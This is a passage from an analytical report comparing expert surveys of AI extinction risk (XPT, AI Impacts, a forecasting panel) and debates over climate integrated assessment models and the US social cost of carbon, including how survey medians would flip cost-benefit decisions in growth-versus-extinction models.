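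Performance weighting has been tested only on questions with known answers, a weakness that matters most for catastrophes. Researchers score experts on some calibration questions and test the weighted forecasts on the rest, and these forecasts do better than equally weighted ones. But someone who judges recent growth statistics well may be no better than anyone else at forecasting the year 2300, and nobody can check whether they are. Howard and Sylvan found it hard even to think of suitable calibration questions for climate damage, so they tested only whether each person's answers were consistent with one another.

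## Expert estimates of AI extinction risk

Pindyck had to run his own survey to learn what climate experts thought about catastrophe. Several groups already ask experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction, so an economist following his advice can start with their results. The medians in the best-known surveys range from 0.38 percent to 10 percent, partly because the groups survey different people and ask different questions.

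### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict and how they could improve, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the tournament brought together specialists in various dangers to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants tried to change each other's minds and could earn money by succeeding.

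The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, quote these figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
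| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, and the debate did little to narrow the gap. The organizers reported that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds. A follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to general worldviews that had little to do with AI.

The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Institute reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which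 superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

The four AI results do not show that the experts' estimates of extinction risk are also more accurate. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Institute found practically no correlation between a person's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. The four results are also weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, since anyone who expected rapid progress would have done well on all of them.

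The misses should still lead the superforecasters to raise their estimate somewhat. During the tournament, they said they would more than quadruple it if they knew that human-level or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Quadrupling their estimate of 0.38 percent gives about 1.5 percent, half the experts' median.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveys many more people and does not have them debate. Katja Grace, who led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Respondents give the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline and includes outcomes in which everyone survives.

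*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the survey, in which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part. The 1,321 who received and answered the extinction question gave a median answer of 5 percent. Depending on the wording, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

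AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10 percent) and analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate rose to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent.

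Opinions may have changed much less than the doubling of the median in one year suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 once just over half of them say 10 or higher. In the fourth round, with three versions of the question combined, 51 percent did. A shift of two or three percentage points in the share of respondents giving such answers could therefore double the median.

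The response rate is about the same as the 9 percent in Pindyck's survey and raises the same doubt about whether the people who replied are representative. For the 2023 round, Grace's team compared groups of researchers and found that most had responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but it cannot show whether worried people within each group were more likely to answer. The team also thinks that the fourth survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it sampled from.

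The wording of AI Impacts' survey questions strongly affects the answers. The researchers surveyed gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to justify, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts cannot fully explain it. If the researchers' dates are this sensitive to wording, their probabilities of extinction may be too.

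People also tend to drop the exact wording when they repeat the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about AI, described the median as a 10 percent chance "that this technology kills us all". A respondent who expected AI to take permanent control but leave people alive would have contributed to the same 10 percent.

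### A panel with conditions, and some smaller polls

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute now runs. Its 339 experts come from industry, academia and elsewhere, and make forecasts every month. In the May and June 2026 wave, they estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years. The Institute's summary of that wave, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, does not give a response rate.

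The Institute asked the experts for separate estimates for two futures. If progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains an assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the chance at 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks, the figures are 5 and 10 percent.

This question suits a growth-versus-extinction model better, because the growth in such a model comes only from very capable AI. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the chance of AI that powerful at only 50 percent, is implying a 6 percent risk of extinction if it is built. But the panel was not asked about extinction. In Jones's models, a 10 percent chance of losing a tenth of humanity is as bad as a 1 percent chance of losing everyone, so the panel's answer could correspond to an extinction risk anywhere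 from 1 to 10 percent.

Newspapers and websites have also run informal polls. *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg gave answers of 60 to 80 percent, while others called the risk low or refused to estimate it. Cybernews polled 103 people online in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that all of them had published or contributed to work on AI. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent or more. These samples are too small and informal to show how common each opinion is.

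Prominent individuals often give 10 percent as well. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the risk at more than 10 percent within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at at least 10 percent, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, and added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." His remarks appear in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

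Some estimates are much higher. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a reported 70 percent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown.

Estimates of 10 percent may be popular partly because people repeat a number they have heard. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers and got an answer of 10 percent. The paper warns that the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes the published surveys. Human experts read those surveys too. The XPT's reading material on AI reportedly listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5 percent.

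The same 10 percent risk also implies a different annual hazard depending on the period it covers. Spread over ten years, it is an extinction hazard of about 1.05 percent a year, and spread over the 75 years to 2100, it is 0.14 percent a year. In Jones's first model, with γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, the planner would use AI for about 4 years at the higher hazard and 23 at the lower. An estimate with no date, such as the AI Impacts median, can't be used in that model until someone chooses a period.

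### Where the recommendation flips

The table compares the survey medians for extinction, or for extinction and disempowerment together, with several cutoffs from earlier in the report. "Adopt" means the median is below the cutoff.

| Model and assumptions | Cutoff | XPT superforecasters, 0.38% | XPT experts, 3% | AI Impacts 2023, 5% | AI Impacts 2024, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner's baseline | 0.28% | reject | reject | reject | reject |
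| Jones, γ = 3, 10% growth | 1.9% | adopt | reject | reject | reject |
| Jones, γ = 2, 10% growth | 4.9% | adopt | adopt | reject | reject |
| Jones, γ = 2, singularity | 7.1% | adopt | adopt | adopt | reject |
| Jones, γ = 2, 10% growth, half the mortality | 29% | adopt | adopt | adopt | adopt |

The choice of survey changes the planner's decision in the three middle rows but not in the first and last, where the assumptions about the value of life or about medicine determine it. With a singularity and unchanged mortality, the planner would have reversed the decision between the 2023 and 2024 rounds of the same survey, possibly because a few percent of respondents answered 10 instead of 5.

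Averaging the estimates does not solve this problem, because the result depends on which average is used. With Jones's value of life, Growiec and Prettner's cutoff is about 16 percent, which falls between the 2024 median of 10 percent and the mean of 18.3 percent. The mean is the right average for a one-time gamble under expected utility, but it depends heavily on the quarter of respondents who said 25 percent or more, and using it means treating their judgment as equal to everyone else's.

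Safety spending is just as sensitive to the risk estimate. In Jones's spending model, with all ten years of cost included, the justified spending is zero at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent and 15.8 percent of GDP a year at the 2024 median of 10 percent. These comparisons assume that the danger strikes at once or within a decade, and a later date would raise the acceptable risk.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

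Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use estimates of AI extinction risk. They argue that officials owe the public a justification when a policy restricts people's freedom, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only a few ways.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of crashing from how often similar drivers have crashed. Statisticians call those similar drivers a reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class. Animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, which people have suggested, reveal little about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

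A tested theory can help estimate a risk when there are no past cases to count. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would ruin world agriculture. For AI, there are estimates of how much computing power would match a human brain, but they are shaky and don't cover whether people would lose control.

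The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on elections or AI benchmarks is little reason to trust a forecaster on extinction, and that ordinary scoring barely detects people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts, except never below 1 percent. They calculate that, under a common logarithmic scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would score better.

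That figure is so large because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 percent, a little over a thousand would be enough. Researchers could in principle assemble a thousand questions about rare events.

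However, the correction does not make the extinction estimates testable. Telling a true risk of 3 percent from one of 0.38 percent would require observing about a hundred comparable technologies. If each carried a 3 percent risk, there would be only a 5 percent chance that none caused extinction, so that outcome would cast doubt on the higher figure. Humanity can observe only one AI transition, and nobody would survive to record an extinction.

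Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Events would eventually expose such a bias in most fields, but not in this one, so surveying more people who share it makes the average look more reliable without making it more accurate.

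This is very close to Pindyck's charge that IAMs present opinion as science. Narayanan and Kapoor direct it at surveys of experts, which is awkward for Pindyck because he proposes such surveys as an alternative to IAMs. They respect the XPT for publishing its participants' reasoning, but want policymakers to ignore polls that only combine researchers' numbers. Pindyck's 2016 survey fits that description fairly well.

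### In defense of the numbers

Defenders of forecasting reply that anyone who takes a position on AI policy already relies on a probability. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but a vaguer one, and people interpret such words very differently. With numbers, two people can at least find out how much they disagree and what evidence would bring them closer.

They also point to forecasts of events that seemed unique. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and at 70 percent on February 11, 2022, while some commentators were still ruling it out. Russia invaded on February 24. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, but there have been many wars and no human extinctions, and a forecast of extinction would not be settled within weeks, as this one was.

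The XPT results so far are evidence against using the accuracy of people's short-run forecasts of AI progress to decide whom to trust about the long run. Defenders hope this method will work, and the idea is sensible. The results cover only 38 questions, and the next large batch will not resolve until 2030.

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a better objection. The essay claims that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but the reader asked how anyone can be confident about which policies increase that risk if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict others. That is a respectable political principle about who has to make the argument, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is.

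Another defense is that a decision seldom requires a precise number. A researcher who models AI risk, commenting on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, recommends working out the threshold at which a particular decision would change before asking about the probability. This helps when all serious estimates fall on the same side of the threshold, but they fall on both sides of each of Jones's cutoffs of 1.9, 4.9 and 7.1 percent.

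Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right to oppose using the estimates for decisions as large as whether to build advanced AI, where the answer depends on differences between surveys that nobody can resolve. Their case is weaker against using the estimates to decide which risks to study. They also accept forecasts of nearer and better-defined events, such as AI's economic effects. Narayanan also co-wrote the paper by Murphy and colleagues on the Institute's panel. The panel later asked its members about catastrophe too.

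### The missing emission cuts

Pindyck's survey of climate experts had some advantages over surveys of AI experts. He asked about five sizes of loss, so he could check each person's answers for consistency and fit a curve to them. AI Impacts asks for one probability that combines extinction with disempowerment. AI experts could also be asked about disasters of several sizes, since the Institute's panel also estimated the probability of a much smaller one, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts' median estimate was 62 percent.

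The climate experts could also use physics to estimate how much warming emissions would cause, but no comparable science links an AI system's capability to the chance of losing control of it.

The largest difference is that no published survey seems to ask AI experts for a counterpart to ΔE, the emission cuts in Pindyck's average SCC. The counterpart would be how much of something society would have to do, or give up, to bring the chance of extinction close to zero. Pindyck's respondents disagreed much less about emissions than about damage.

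Experts would first need to agree on what happens without a policy. Pindyck specified that governments would take no further action. The AI Impacts question has no such condition, so respondents may already be counting on regulation. Suppose an expert thinks the risk is 20 percent without regulation and 2 percent with it, and is 90 percent sure that regulation will come. The expert's overall estimate would then be 3.8 percent, which is below Jones's cutoff of 4.9 percent, but a government that decided not to regulate because of this estimate would face a 20 percent risk by the expert's own reckoning. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubts that AI has a clear no-policy baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell them.

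*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to comparing risks with and without mitigation. It reports a Delphi study, which surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. Under business as usual, the experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. With "pragmatic mitigations", the number fell to five. Experts can therefore answer such questions, but the study's examples of a catastrophe are a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, the second of which is less than a thousandth of a year's world output. A count of risks above 10 percent also doesn't show how much each risk fell or what the mitigations would cost.

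An AI version of ΔE also needs a unit. Tons of CO2 can be added up, and each ton does the same harm whoever emits it. Computing power can be added up too, but the same amount may train a harmless system or a dangerous one. Safety research spending is easy to count, but nobody has measured what a dollar of it achieves. Years of delay may be the most natural unit, and the panel's two scenarios can roughly illustrate it.

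The median expert puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent if AI progress is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow. If the catastrophe would kill everyone and a life is worth $10 million, this 8-point reduction is worth $800,000 per American, before discounting and without allowing for people who would have died of other causes by then. Suppose slow progress amounts to a delay of 20 years, a number invented for this example. Each year of delay is then worth $40,000 per person, about half of annual GDP per person. If the catastrophe would kill only a tenth of the population, each year is worth $4,000. A government would still have to subtract the growth and medical progress that people lose by waiting.

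Even this calculation assumes that a policy of slowing AI down would produce the panel's slow scenario. The experts may instead have pictured a world in which AI proved harder to build than expected, and that world could be safe for reasons outside any government's control. AI researchers also disagree about whether slower is better. When AI Impacts asked in its fourth survey which worldwide pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster one, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one, according to Portfolio. Far more, 72 percent, wanted more research on AI safety, so a survey that asked how much research would be enough might be more useful than one about delay.

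## Why modelers defend the models

Expert surveys give governments a wide range of answers, but an agency that regulates cars or power plants has to put some value on a ton of CO2. If it leaves the value out, it treats the ton as harmless in its cost-benefit analysis. Defenders of IAMs therefore ask what officials should use instead.

### A number for the courts

In 2006, the US agency that sets fuel-economy standards assigned no value to cutting CO2 emissions in its analysis of new rules for light trucks, because published estimates varied so much. A federal appeals court rejected this as arbitrary in 2008, saying that the value "is certainly not zero". Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, use the case to argue that regulators need a numerical estimate and some measure of its uncertainty. Stock had served on President Obama's Council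 of Economic Advisers, which helped to run the Interagency Working Group.

The numbers that agencies improvised after the ruling were hardly better than zero. The fuel-economy agency first proposed $7 a ton, the average of $14 for damage worldwide and $0 for damage within the United States. A few months later it raised those figures to $33 and $2. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drew on the same collection of 125 published estimates. The fuel-economy agency had averaged them all, but the EPA used only the newer ones and separated them by discount rate, which gave worldwide figures of $40 and $68.

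Once the Working Group had set common values, courts could hold agencies to them. In 2014, a federal judge in Colorado overturned a decision to let a company expand coal mining in a national forest. Officials had left out the cost of the emissions, saying no standard method existed for measuring it. The judge replied that the Working Group's SCC was such a method.

These rulings support Metcalf and Stock's claim that ignorance does not excuse a regulator from choosing a value, but they don't show that the value has to come from an IAM. Metcalf and Stock also write that, as far as they know, the SCC had never been the deciding factor in a major regulation. If so, errors in the SCC did less harm than Pindyck feared, but regulators also had less need for an accurate estimate.

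### Judging the alternatives

Metcalf and Stock propose five criteria for any official method:

1. It should use the best available science and measure the remaining uncertainty.
2. Other people should be able to reproduce the result, and nonexperts should be able to understand the method.
3. Outside experts should review it, and officials should update it regularly.
4. It should help researchers see which gaps in knowledge matter most.
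5. Courts should be unlikely to find it arbitrary, and politicians should have as little influence over it as possible.

They then compare the Working Group's method with five alternatives.

| Alternative | Metcalf and Stock's main objection |
|---|---|
| Use no SCC until the science improves | This amounts to a value of zero, which is certainly wrong |
| Let each agency choose its own SCC | Agencies duplicate work and the public cannot follow the result |
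| Average existing carbon prices, such as those in Sweden and California | These prices reflect what industries and voters will accept |
| Build an official government IAM | Many modeling choices would look political, and the government might not keep the necessary staff |
| Ask a panel of experts | Nobody could reproduce the panel's judgment, and politics would affect who sits on it |

The last row is Pindyck's proposal, which Metcalf and Stock imagine as a standing panel that meets every five years to reconsider the SCC. They accept that it could satisfy several of their criteria. Their harshest objection assumes that Pindyck would forbid the panel to use IAMs, which he does not propose. A court might well call such a ban arbitrary, since it would make experts ignore a whole class of scientific tools, but Pindyck expects some experts to base their opinions on IAMs and writes, "That's fine".

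Defenders of the models also complain that a panel concerned only with catastrophes would ignore the harm that ordinary warming does to poor countries. This is a fair criticism of Pindyck's 2015 proposal, though in his survey a year later he asked about losses as small as 2 percent of GDP.

The defenders' point about reproducibility is harder to answer. Two expert panels could study the same evidence and give different numbers, and nobody could say which had made a mistake. IAMs also give different results, but an analyst can trace the differences to particular equations. The Working Group never did this for FUND's much lower damage estimates, although Metcalf and Stock mention that other researchers later worked out the reasons.

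Metcalf and Stock concluded that estimating the SCC should be a process with regular updates. They recommended a fixed schedule and reviews by the National Academy of Sciences, which they thought would also protect the estimate from political interference. They did not anticipate that a president could abolish the process.

### Insight without precision

John Weyant, an engineer and energy modeler at Stanford, replies to Pindyck directly in *Integrated assessment of climate change* (2014). He agrees that Pindyck's empirical criticisms deserve careful study, but writes that calling IAMs useless "fundamentally misconceives the enterprise". Nobody can solve the equations for the economy, the carbon cycle and the climate in their head. A model lets people work out what would follow from a given set of assumptions.

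Some of the best evidence for this comes from critics of DICE. Ackerman and colleagues found that raising either the damage exponent or the climate sensitivity alone had a limited effect on the model's results, while raising both led to severe losses, which few people would have guessed without running the model.

Weyant also lists lessons that policymakers have learned from IAMs. Carbon markets and taxes can cut emissions more cheaply than detailed rules, cuts cost more if many countries do not take part, and a cap on emissions can make carbon prices volatile. These lessons are useful, but they concern the cost of cutting emissions, which economists can study without a damage function. *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (Weyant 2017) distinguishes detailed models, which need not put a dollar value on all climate damage, from highly aggregated ones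 that calculate an optimal carbon price. Pindyck criticized only the aggregated models, so much of Weyant's list defends models that Pindyck did not criticize.

Weyant makes modest claims for the aggregated models. He reports that, even with similar inputs, PAGE gives a carbon price about four times as high as DICE's, which is about four times as high as FUND's. He calls the results a good place to start thinking about policy and a "poor place to finish". Pindyck would object mainly to calling them a good place to start.

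In his 2017 article, Weyant adds that much of the uncertainty reflects incomplete science and would remain however modelers built their models. That is a good reason not to blame modelers for the uncertainty, but Pindyck objects to how they handle it. If scientists don't know how much damage 5°C of warming would do, a model that puts a single dollar figure on the damage doesn't make it any less uncertain.

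### Nordhaus's answer

According to Weyant, Nordhaus accepted many of Pindyck's individual criticisms in a 2014 paper but still considered the models useful. In the abstract, Nordhaus gives an SCC of $18.60 a ton and lists the discount rate and possible catastrophes among the main open issues.

A longer defense, *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2017), doesn't mention Pindyck. It presents IAMs as calibrated models, meaning that modelers set the parameters using outside evidence when a system is too complex for statistical estimation or the relevant data don't exist. Nordhaus points out that scientists build climate models this way too.

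The comparison with climate models supports Nordhaus's case less than it seems to. Climate modelers can calibrate to known physics and check their models against more than a century of temperature records. But damage studies generally stop at about 3°C, as Nordhaus acknowledges, so nobody has outside evidence for calibrating the damage function at higher temperatures.

He also examined how DICE had changed over 25 years. Most of the large revisions were to the economic parts, including output and damage, while the environmental parts changed much less. This fits Pindyck's view that economists know less about damage than scientists know about warming.

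Nordhaus then tested how much uncertainty about five inputs, including climate sensitivity and damage, affects the social cost of carbon (SCC). The average SCC was only about 15 percent higher than his best guess. But he did not vary the discount rate, and in the same model the SCC rises from $22 to $133 as that rate falls from 5 to 2.5 percent. He also kept DICE's equations fixed, which is what Pindyck usually objects to in Monte Carlo simulations.

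Nordhaus has compared IAMs to a fuzzy telescope. Weisbach, a law professor who reviewed one of his books, argues that a hazy glimpse of the future is better than none. Pindyck replies that this might be true if modelers were honest about how unclear the view is, but they often are not.

### Small models and black boxes

Pindyck concedes part of the argument that explicit models are better than the vague ones in experts' heads. His own formula for the average social cost of carbon is a model too. He prefers it because anyone can follow it and because using it doesn't require pretending that economists know the damage function.

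Once he has conceded this, the disagreement is about how large and detailed a model should be. Researchers at Resources for the Future gave the best reply on that point soon after his 2013 paper, calling the whole critique "much ado about nothing". They accepted that IAMs convert temperature into lost GDP in a simplistic way, but noted that modelers do this openly and build on detailed studies of particular industries. They also pointed out that the Working Group published results for several discount rates, so readers could see how the rate affected them.

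DICE does not fit Pindyck's description of IAMs well. He calls them black boxes made of many equations that are hard to judge one at a time and harder to understand together. According to Nordhaus, the simplest version of DICE has 12 behavioral equations and about 240 lines of code, and it can simulate 1,000 years in five seconds. Anyone can download it and change the assumptions. Pindyck's description fits the largest IAMs better, since some have as many as half a million variables.

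But being able to read an equation doesn't make it correct. An economist can find the exponent in DICE's damage function within minutes and still have no way of knowing whether it should be 2 or 3. Modelers can therefore point to openness to rebut the charge that they hide their assumptions, but not the charge that they made them up.

### The charge of dishonesty

Pindyck's moral argument is that a computer model makes an opinion look like a scientific result. His precedent is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that used computer simulations to argue that industrial society was heading for collapse. He reduces the book's argument to a few steps: the earth contains a finite amount of oil, copper and other minerals, industry depends on them, they will therefore run out, leaving people poor, and so society should use much less of them now.

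The argument leaves out prices. As copper becomes scarce, its price rises, buyers use less of it, and companies look for substitutes. Pindyck writes that most resource prices have fallen since then, after adjusting for inflation. He credits Nordhaus with showing in the 1970s that such models amounted to the simple argument with some growth rates added. Pindyck now makes a similar criticism of Nordhaus's own model, DICE. In Pindyck's view, the public trusted the simulations because they came from a computer. He also cites stock-market analysts who predict prices from patterns in past prices and use technical jargon to make this sound scientific.

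Pindyck says he does not put IAMs on the same level as *The Limits to Growth*, because their developers try to follow climate science and economics. The precedent is therefore better evidence of how readers respond to models than of whether IAMs are sound. Economists could say exactly what was wrong with *The Limits to Growth*, and they had a theory of prices to put in its place. They can also name effects that a model of climate damage omits, but they don't have the correct damage equation any more than the modelers do.

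Politicians do tend to drop the caveats, as Pindyck fears. The Working Group had called its estimates provisional, but in 2014 two US senators proposed a carbon fee of $42 a ton based on its central figure. Metcalf and Stock report that the senators' press release described that figure as "the value of the harms caused by carbon pollution".

Pindyck would limit the models to teaching. He praises Nordhaus for using DICE to explain how emissions lead to warming and economic harm, and argues that a model can give a coherent explanation even if its numbers are unreliable. He objects when economists use the same model to calculate the best policy, and says those who claim it can determine the social cost of carbon (SCC) "should be ashamed".

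Pindyck's critique did not persuade all modelers. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) still introduces IAMs as "crucial tools". Pindyck himself has not entirely separated the two uses, because he recommended a carbon tax at the Working Group's figure. Weyant listed this as a further concern about the critique.

### Setting the target first

In *The economics of immense risk, urgent action and radical change* (2022), Nicholas Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor argue that IAMs handle extreme risk badly and underestimate how quickly technology can improve once governments support it. They propose that governments instead start by choosing a limit on warming, based on the scientific evidence of danger, and then work out which policies would meet it. Those policies would include a carbon price high enough to deliver its share of the emissions cuts.

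The method needs no damage function and no survey of expected losses. Suppose a country has to cut its emissions by 100 million tons a year. It can cut 40 million by insulating buildings at $20 a ton, another 40 million with wind power at $60, and 40 million more with heat pumps at $150. It needs all of the first two and half of the third, so the carbon price has to be $150. A target of 80 million tons would need a price of only $60.

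Britain has valued carbon in this way since 2009. In 2021 the government revised its value for a ton emitted in 2020 to £241, or about $310, with a range from £120 to £361. It also raised the value for 2030 from about £80 to £280, largely because Parliament had adopted a stricter target.

The British method has an advantage, because abatement costs are easier to learn about than the damage from 5°C of warming, and every new wind farm provides some evidence about them. But the method moves the hard judgment from the damage function to the target. Somebody still has to decide whether a limit of 2°C is worth what it costs, and a carbon price derived from that limit can't help them decide. In the 2017 version of DICE, the carbon price for 2020 was $35 if the model chose the best amount of warming and $229 if policy had to keep warming below 2.5°C. Nordhaus would say that the 2.5°C limit costs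 more than it is worth, and Stern would say that DICE underestimates the danger, so the method doesn't settle their disagreement about damage.

### From $21 to no figure

The US figure rose from 2010 to 2016, fell sharply during Donald Trump's first term, and rose again under Joe Biden before the government abandoned it in 2025. The SCC is higher for tons emitted later, so the table lists estimates for a ton emitted in the same year, 2020.

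| Year of estimate | Central value for a ton emitted in 2020 | Prices used |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $26 | 2007 dollars |
| 2016 | $42 | 2007 dollars |
| 2021 | $51 | 2020 dollars |
| 2023 (EPA) | $190 | 2020 dollars |

President Trump disbanded the Working Group in March 2017. *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that he also withdrew its reports, shortly after the National Academies had published detailed recommendations for improving them. Agencies then counted only the damage within the United States, often at a higher discount rate, which lowered the social cost of carbon to about $1 to $7 a ton. President Biden revived the group in 2021. Its figure of $51 a ton was just the 2016 estimate adjusted for inflation.

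The EPA's new calculation, which produced the $190 estimate, used recent studies of damage and the growth forecasts that Rennert and Prest's team had obtained from its panel of economists. It also lowered the central discount rate from 3 to 2 percent. At 2.5 percent, a rate that both groups reported, the estimate rose from $76 to $120. Better evidence and newer models therefore multiplied the figure by about 1.6, while the lower discount rate multiplied it by about 2.4. Pindyck was right that the discount rate has the larger effect, but the effect of better evidence was also substantial.

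Trump disbanded the group again on January 20, 2025. In his order, *Unleashing American Energy*, he wrote that the SCC had "a poor basis in empirical science" and told the EPA to consider eliminating it from permits and regulations. In May 2025, the White House told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. In February 2026, the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health, the legal basis for its limits on emissions from cars.

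### What opponents made of Pindyck

The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market group that opposes climate regulation, had quoted Pindyck since 2013, when it put the words "close to useless" in a heading. After his second paper, the Institute published a post made up largely of quotations from it, under a heading that included the words "Useless" and "Dishonest". The post presented the quotations as the truth about what the public had been told was "settled science". This confuses Pindyck's doubts about the economics with doubts about whether emissions warm the planet. He did not doubt that they do, but he doubted that economists could put a price on warming, and he thought climate sensitivity was poorly known.

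Researchers at Resources for the Future warned in 2013 that critics of climate policy had stopped at the first words of Pindyck's abstract and ignored his conclusion, where he says that his criticism does not justify doing nothing.

Nobody has shown that Pindyck influenced either of Trump's orders. A link is plausible, since the Institute's president, Thomas Pyle, led Trump's transition team for the Department of Energy after the 2016 election. But the administration wanted to end climate regulation and would probably have discarded the SCC without Pindyck.

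Still, the two withdrawals are a fair test of what happens when a government drops a doubtful estimate. Pindyck hoped for a simpler estimate based on expert opinion, with a carbon tax in the meantime, but the first withdrawal led to a value close to zero and the second to no value. The better analysis came from people at the National Academies, and then at Resources for the Future and the EPA, who kept the process and repaired it.

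This supports Metcalf and Stock on the practical question, because the regulator counted an unknown value as zero, and zero was the one value they were sure was wrong. Pindyck's criticism may still be true, since a number can be badly grounded even if its opponents have worse motives than its defenders.

### The same defenses for AI

Growth-versus-extinction models have a stronger claim to transparency than any IAM because they have so few equations, but someone still has to check them. Two economists who discussed Jones's paper on safety spending missed the apparent accounting mistake in its model, which remained in the published version. If this can happen with a handful of equations, publishing a large IAM's code offers less protection against errors than the model's defenders suggest.

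Weyant's defense applies better to models of AI risk. Jones's first model can be used to work out what someone must believe to favor a policy. In his example, 40 years of AI use multiply consumption by 55. With logarithmic utility, this plan makes sense as long as the extinction hazard is no more than 1 percent a year, or 33 percent in total. With γ = 2, the value of a year of life rises to 7 × 55 − 1, or about 380 times a year's consumption. The hazard then has to be below 0.1/380, or 0.026 percent a year, which is about a 1 percent chance over the 40 years.

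A minister who favors the plan but puts the total risk at 10 percent must therefore have a γ below about 1.4, or be counting on a benefit that this model leaves out, such as longer lives. Defenders of explicit models value this kind of calculation because it turns a vague enthusiasm for growth into a claim that other people can dispute, even though it does not settle whether the minister is right.

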